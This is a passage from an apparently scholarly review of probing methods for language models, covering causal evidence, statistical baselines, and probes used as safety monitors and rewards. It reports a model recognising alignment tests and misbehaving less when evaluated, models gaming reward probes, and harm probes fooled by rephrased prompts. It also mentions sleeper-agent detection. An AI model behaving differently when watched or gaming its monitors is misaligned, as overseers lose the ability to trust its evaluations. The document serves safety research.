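A probe's direction can also combine features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* tried to separate the two in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers told Gemma to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. Their probe still distinguished true statements from false ones at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.98.

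They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive Gemma's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each one. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though we would expect fewer than one by chance.

The researchers then removed three sets of features and counted how many of Gemma's answers flipped. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score far more than removing the shared ones did. Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign that the model had broken down.

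The difference between 27% and 6% overstates the contrast, because the 27% comes from removing 54 shared features. Removing only 16 shared features flipped 12% to 13% of answers. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones 8.5%, a fairly modest gap. The shared features flipped more answers in every check, but the probe-only features still flipped many more than random ones did, so it would be wrong to call them unused.

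Nearly all of the flips went from "True" to "False", and Gemma's answers became slightly less accurate. Removing the features therefore made the model less likely to answer "True" rather than making it honest.

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers. By Jiang's argument, the other 82% could still have depended on whether the statement was true, since Gemma may have had that information in other directions as well. The study doesn't report training a new probe after the removal. It does show that, in the one layer of the one model tested, a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to the feature's effect on the model.

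### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which makes these disputes easier to sort out. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to their refusal example. Let h be the activations at some layer and y the refusal label.

The first rung is *association*, which here means that the activations predict refusal, so p(y | h) differs from p(y). A probe tests only for association, so it shows only that refusal can be decoded from the activations.

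The second rung is *intervention*, where we ask how often the model refuses if we set the activations to some value h̃, written p(y | do(h := h̃)). The "do" means that we set the activations to that value rather than wait for prompts where they already have it. In the first version of the toy model, inputs where b is +1 nearly always get a "yes", but setting b to +1 doesn't produce one. Evidence from this rung covers only prompts like those tested, so it doesn't show that the change would work on new jailbreaks.

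Questions on the third rung are *counterfactual*. An example is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. An average effect can't answer this. If an intervention raises the number of refusals from 20 to 60 in 100 prompts, it might have added 40 refusals, or added 55 and removed 15, and either way we don't know what it did to the prompt we care about. An answer applies only to that one run of the model, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

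Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence from one rung never justifies claims on the next, and that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable. The second point seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt twice, change the activations the second time, and see whether it refuses, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. But nobody can easily check a counterfactual about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To do that, the researcher would have to know that the change to the activations altered only this recognition.

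The same gap affects the second rung. Amnesic probing measures the effect of deleting 264 particular directions from BERT, but the claim that BERT uses part of speech is about the effect of deleting part of speech itself. Kumar et al. and Canby et al. show how much these two interventions can differ.

Even a clean intervention may be consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart an equivalence class. They compare them to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In the toy model, "the model ignores b" and "the model uses b but also has a" are in the same class if the only experiment is to zero b.

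### Information, use and misrepresentation

Different experiments could separate those two hypotheses. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
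- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could get the property wrong for some input.

Harding matches each condition with an experiment. A probe tests for information about a property. To test for use, the researcher removes the information and checks whether the model performs worse, as in amnesic probing. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher alters the activations so that they indicate a different value of the property, and checks whether the model behaves as if the input had that value.

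The third condition, that a representation can be wrong, comes from an old concern in philosophy. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire the way a map can be wrong about a coastline. A sailor who trusts an inaccurate map will go wrong in a predictable way. Similarly, if a model's activations represent a singular subject as plural, the model should make the mistakes we'd expect from that error, such as choosing a plural verb.

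The third experiment is more demanding than the second because a switch tests a prediction about *which* mistake the model will make, while removal tests only whether it gets worse, which almost any damage could cause. The switch also distinguishes the two versions of the toy model. Changing b from +1 to −1 has no effect on the first version. In the second, it makes a + b equal to zero, so the sum no longer determines an answer, and changing a as well reverses the original answer.

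AlterRep's results on BERT appear to meet this standard, but they are ambiguous. Switching the subject's number at the last layer made BERT choose the wrong form of the verb almost every time, at most settings of the method. Canby and colleagues made the switch at the position of the missing verb, just before BERT outputs it. Because a verb agrees with its subject, the direction they switched might encode the subject's number or merely the number of the verb BERT is about to output. In the second case, the test would be nearly as circular as the last-layer probe. If a switch at the word "boy" in an early layer also changed the verb, that would be better evidence that BERT represents the subject's number.

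David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same contrast between information and use. He asks whether we can read a system's beliefs and desires from its internal states. Probes can find information in those states, but the system may not use that information, and it would be odd to call unused information a belief.

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute. They train classifiers on scans of a brain region to predict, for example, what kind of object someone is looking at, and often take success as evidence that the region represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is mistaken. A classifier may pick up patterns that the rest of the brain doesn't use, and a linear classifier's success doesn't show that the brain reads the activity in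 the same way.

They recommend testing whether the classifier predicts behaviour. If a region's activity guides how people sort images, then people should find images easier to sort, and respond to them faster, when the activity lies far from the classifier's dividing line. This pattern would be better evidence than accuracy alone, because the classifier was never trained on response times. It would still be an association, though, and b in the first version of the toy model would pass a similar test because it matches the model's answers 95% of the time. Neuroscientists often have to settle for such evidence because they can rarely alter activity in a human brain precisely. Researchers who study language models can change any activation they like, so they have less excuse for stopping at an association.

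## What should a probing study report for each kind of claim?

A study doesn't need an intervention if it only claims that a label is decodable, but it needs much more than a high AUROC if it claims to explain refusals. The table shows what each of the four claims requires, using refusal and harmfulness as the example.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Result that would defeat it | Wording it licenses |
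|---|---|---|---|
| The label is decodable | A held-out score clearly above what the same procedure gets with shuffled labels | The score is at chance on new data of the same kind | "A linear probe at layer 20 predicts refusals on prompts like these with an AUROC of 0.97" |
| The probe measures the property in its name | The score changes when the property changes, and not when correlated attributes do | The score follows a nuisance attribute wherever the two disagree | "On the prompts we tested, the score tracks harmfulness and not wording" |
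| The model uses the property | Changing the property in the activations changes the output as predicted, and control changes of the same size don't | A complete change to the property leaves the output as it was | "Changing this direction at layer 20 changes how often the model refuses these prompts" |
| The property explains the behaviour | Evidence of use, and correct predictions in new cases where rival explanations predict something else | A rival explanation predicts those cases better | "The model refuses these prompts largely because it represents them as harmful" |

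The wording for a claim about use refers to a direction, not to harmfulness. To say that the model uses *harmfulness*, a study also has to show that the direction measures harmfulness.

### Choosing the layer and the probe

A researcher who trains a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best one has run 32 tests. Suppose no layer carries any information about the label, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each layer needs a p-value below 0.0016. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive to at most 5%, but it is stricter than necessary when the layers are so similar.

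Researchers can more simply choose the layer, the token position and the kind of probe on development data, then run the chosen probe once on a test set. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of choosing the layer on the test data instead, using models trained on recordings of brain activity. Across 36 comparisons, this inflated the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In nine of the 36, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because of this inflation.

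An error of 0.034 is about the size of the effects researchers want to interpret. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), for example, using the best layer of a Qwen2.5 model instead of the last one lowered a truth probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a careless choice of layer could produce a difference of that size when there is no real effect.

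### What an interval covers

Training the same probe with different random seeds shows how much its score varies by chance. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 seeds of each kind of probe for Gemini and used validation data to pick the best. They then resampled these runs to estimate how often one kind would beat another. The probe they selected beat the linear ones in every resample, but they couldn't tell which of several good designs was best.

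Repeating training with different random seeds doesn't test whether a result would hold for other data. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), another study of brain recordings, states that its intervals from five seeds measure variation from training randomness on one set of patients, not uncertainty about new patients. For language models, the equivalent of a patient is a group of related prompts, so researchers should resample whole groups.

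*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call tools, resampled families of related scenarios. For one choice of layer, 3,491 of its 10,000 resamples contained only safe or only unsafe responses, so they had no valid score. We'd expect almost exactly this number if all the examples of one class came from a single family out of ten, since the chance of missing that family in ten draws is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. *PRISM* warns that the intervals from this resampling are weak evidence and don't account for picking the best of many layers. Without the resampling, readers might not have noticed how little data the choice of layer depended on.

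### Testing against networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it didn't correct for the many tests it ran.

Méloux and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), produced the same kind of result with a BERT model that had random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found "significant" correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons removes these. But a probe on a random network can also succeed for a real reason, because the words of a sentence stay partly readable after passing through random layers. No correction removes that, so Méloux and colleagues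 compare the trained model with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random networks. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained model, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 0.0099.

They ran this test with 100 random networks on three tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT were far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish BERT from the random copies at any layer. BERT's lead grew in the later layers, though, so a larger test might have found a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model and random networks that kept Pythia's trained word vectors. Probes on the word vectors alone had an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers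 reduced it to about 0.38, and Pythia's own final layers clearly beat the random ones.

Méloux and colleagues say that the number of random networks, B, need not be large, since 20 are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. That is true for one layer. Testing all 12 of BERT's layers with a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0042, which 100 random networks can never reach and which requires at least 239. Comparing the model's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer, because it is a single test.

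A label may still be decodable from a layer that fails this test, as parts of speech are from BERT's early layers. A study should say which baseline it used, because shuffled labels test whether a label is decodable, while random networks test what training added.

Other methods have this problem too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the scores that researchers use to rate sparse autoencoders. A language model writes a description of each feature, then uses the description to judge which marked words in a text activate the feature. The feature's interpretability score is the model's AUROC on this task. In many settings, especially the larger Pythia models, features from randomised networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

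The interpretability scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. So the scores reflect consistent structure in the text, which a random network passes on. But they didn't capture how the random and trained networks' features differed. The random networks' features mostly responded to one word or a few, while the trained networks' features became less tied to single words in later layers.

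### Auditing a refusal probe

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on activations from a prompt's last token to predict whether a model will refuse the prompt. The researcher wants to claim that the probe measures whether the model recognises a request as harmful, and that this recognition causes the model to refuse. All five results in this audit are invented.

A probe's AUROC of 0.97 on held-out prompts shows that refusal is decodable from these activations, provided the researcher chose the layer using other data and kept related prompts on the same side of the train-test split. The other three claims have no evidence yet.

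*With shuffled labels, the same procedure gets 0.52.* If the test set has 200 refused and 200 answered prompts, chance alone would typically move the AUROC about 0.03 from 0.5, so 0.52 is consistent with chance. The claim of decodability still holds, and a fault in the procedure is now a less likely explanation for the 0.97. The researcher should repeat the shuffle at least 20 times, because a single result could be high or low by chance. Shuffling also breaks every link between prompts and labels, including links through particular words, so it can't show what the probe relies on.

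*A classifier given only the text scores 0.95.* The decodability claim still holds, but the probe's 0.97 is no longer evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. The claim that it measures harmfulness is still open, since the model may represent harm as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar pattern in real data. Their probes separated malicious from harmless prompts with over 98% accuracy, and simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%.

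On matched prompts that differ only in harmfulness, the probe gets 0.71. One pair might be questions about how to pick the lock on "my front door" and on "my neighbour's front door". The probe's lead over chance has shrunk from 0.47 to 0.21, so the claim that it measures harmfulness fails as stated, but the weaker claim that its score depends partly on harmfulness still stands. The researcher should also check which of these prompts the model refuses. If it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, a refusal probe should give those requests high scores, and only the name "harmfulness" is wrong.

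In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased a selection of these, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had mostly been responding to the phrasing. The researchers conclude that such probes learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness, which seems right for the probes they trained. But the harmless training prompts came from different datasets than the malicious ones and were phrased differently, so the probes weren't trained to separate phrasing from harm. A probe trained on malicious and harmless prompts with matched phrasing might do better with the same activations.

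*After the researcher ablates the probe's direction, refusals fall from 80% to 78%.* On 500 harmful prompts, that is a net drop of ten refusals, and ablating random directions might do as much. This result gives almost no support to the claim that the model uses this information, but it doesn't refute it. The researcher should train a new probe on the altered activations. If it scores 0.96, the information is still there and the ablation barely tested the claim. If it scores 0.5, the model's refusals hardly depend on anything a linear probe can read at that layer.

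No evidence supports the claim that the probe explains refusals. The researcher can report that refusal can be decoded from the model's activations about as well as from the text alone, and that the probe's score partly tracks harmfulness.

### When prediction is enough

A probe that fails this audit could still make a good monitor or training reward, because both uses require it to be accurate under the conditions of use, but neither requires it to explain anything. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to make Gemma 3 12B state fewer falsehoods. Some probes found factual claims in Gemma's answers and predicted which were false. Gemma then tried to retract or correct the flagged claims, and other probes scored its attempts. Those scores helped set the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

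The labels for the probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search. Using Gemini as the reward would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,800. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Ten percentage points of this came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from fixing the flagged ones. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate.

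Prasad and colleagues say the mechanisms behind these changes remain "elusive", but that doesn't undermine the result. How well the probes work in the running system matters much more. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In use, it had to read the retrained model's activations and rely on another probe to find the claims. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it flagged only 56% of the false claims. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the system needs the 56% figure and couldn't have inferred it from the validation AUROC.

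A probe used as a reward also has to stay accurate when a model is trained against it, since the model may learn to produce outputs that the probe scores too highly. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained couldn't alter the activations directly. The corrections improved during training when graded by Gemini, but Gemini had also supplied the probes' labels, so the grading would miss any mistakes it made consistently in both roles. The researchers checked many labels by hand, and they acknowledge that longer training might still defeat the probes.

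### The pragmatic position

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) defends this practical approach in general. His team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now measures its progress on proxy tasks, concrete tasks chosen so that success on them would be real progress towards making advanced AI go well. He recommends starting with the simplest methods, including probes.

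The team's experience is a good argument for this. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and Nanda thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks than by improving their technical scores. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would generalise better to new kinds of data, but this mostly turned out to be false when researchers tested it.

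His main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know the whole mechanism to do this. But the 8% is informative about the model's real tendencies only if the direction represents evaluation awareness and subtracting it doesn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. So practical work can also depend on claims about what a direction measures and what it does.

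*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that measuring success in this way crowds out understanding, because methods that look inside a model have to compete with simpler ones that don't, and only work that beats the baseline survives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to the pragmatic view, but adds that a test of usefulness can mislead as badly as any other if it has no null comparison or measure of uncertainty.

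An unexplained correlation may also fail when conditions change. In *False Sense of Security*, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on prompts from the datasets it was trained on, but it caught only 0.5% and 0.4% of the prompts in two other malicious collections. Someone who knew that the probe relied on phrasing might have predicted this. But Wang, Wei and colleagues found the failure without an explanation, by testing the probe on other collections, and anyone planning to deploy a monitor can do the same. Explanations are most valuable for conditions that nobody can test in advance, such as attacks not yet invented.

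Some uses of probes also require convincing other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a suspicious reading from a deception probe is unlikely to persuade decision-makers to take costly action unless they can also see the model doing something bad. The probe could still help by showing investigators where to look.

### Existing guidance and tools

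Researchers can automate some of these checks with Probe-Ably, a tool that Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Does My Representation Capture X?*. The user supplies activations and labels, and Probe-Ably creates a control task, trains linear and hidden-layer probes of varying complexity, and plots their accuracy and selectivity. Under its guidelines, users should distrust accuracy where selectivity is low, and trust a comparison between models more if it holds at many levels of probe complexity.

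If the user doesn't provide a control task, Probe-Ably creates one by assigning random labels to the examples. If two occurrences of "book" got different labels, memorising words wouldn't help on the test set, so selectivity would look high however much the probe could memorise. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this in their own demonstration by using Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a fixed label.

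Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies:

- Report a control task.
- Use the simplest probe unless there is a reason for a more complex one.
- Test causal relevance by intervening.
- Show the trend across layers as well as the peak.
- Distinguish encoding a property from using it.
- Check that results are stable across seeds and data splits.

Neither they nor Ferreira and colleagues ask for a text-only classifier or a test of nuisance attributes, although these would have exposed the main weaknesses of the invented refusal probe. Both checks seem more important for a safety probe than the trend across layers.

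Researchers widely agree that a probe needs some kind of random baseline, and that its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. They disagree more about how simple the probe should be. Barez and colleagues prefer simple probes, Ferreira and colleagues recommend trying probes of varying complexity, and Pimentel and colleagues at first argued for the most accurate probe available.

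It is also unclear whether every study needs an intervention, but the sensible rule is to require one only from studies that claim the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues include an intervention in their standards, but they accept the detector for sleeper agents without one because its purpose was detection. They also consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's alignment or safety from probing results. That doesn't rule out monitors like Gemini's, which flag dangerous requests rather than certify that a model is safe.

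Méloux and colleagues make the most demanding proposal, which is that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence equally well instead of picking one. Researchers would specify in advance which explanations are allowed and which experiments have to distinguish them. They can list the candidate explanations for a tiny network, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding experiments to distinguish them in large networks is still an open problem.
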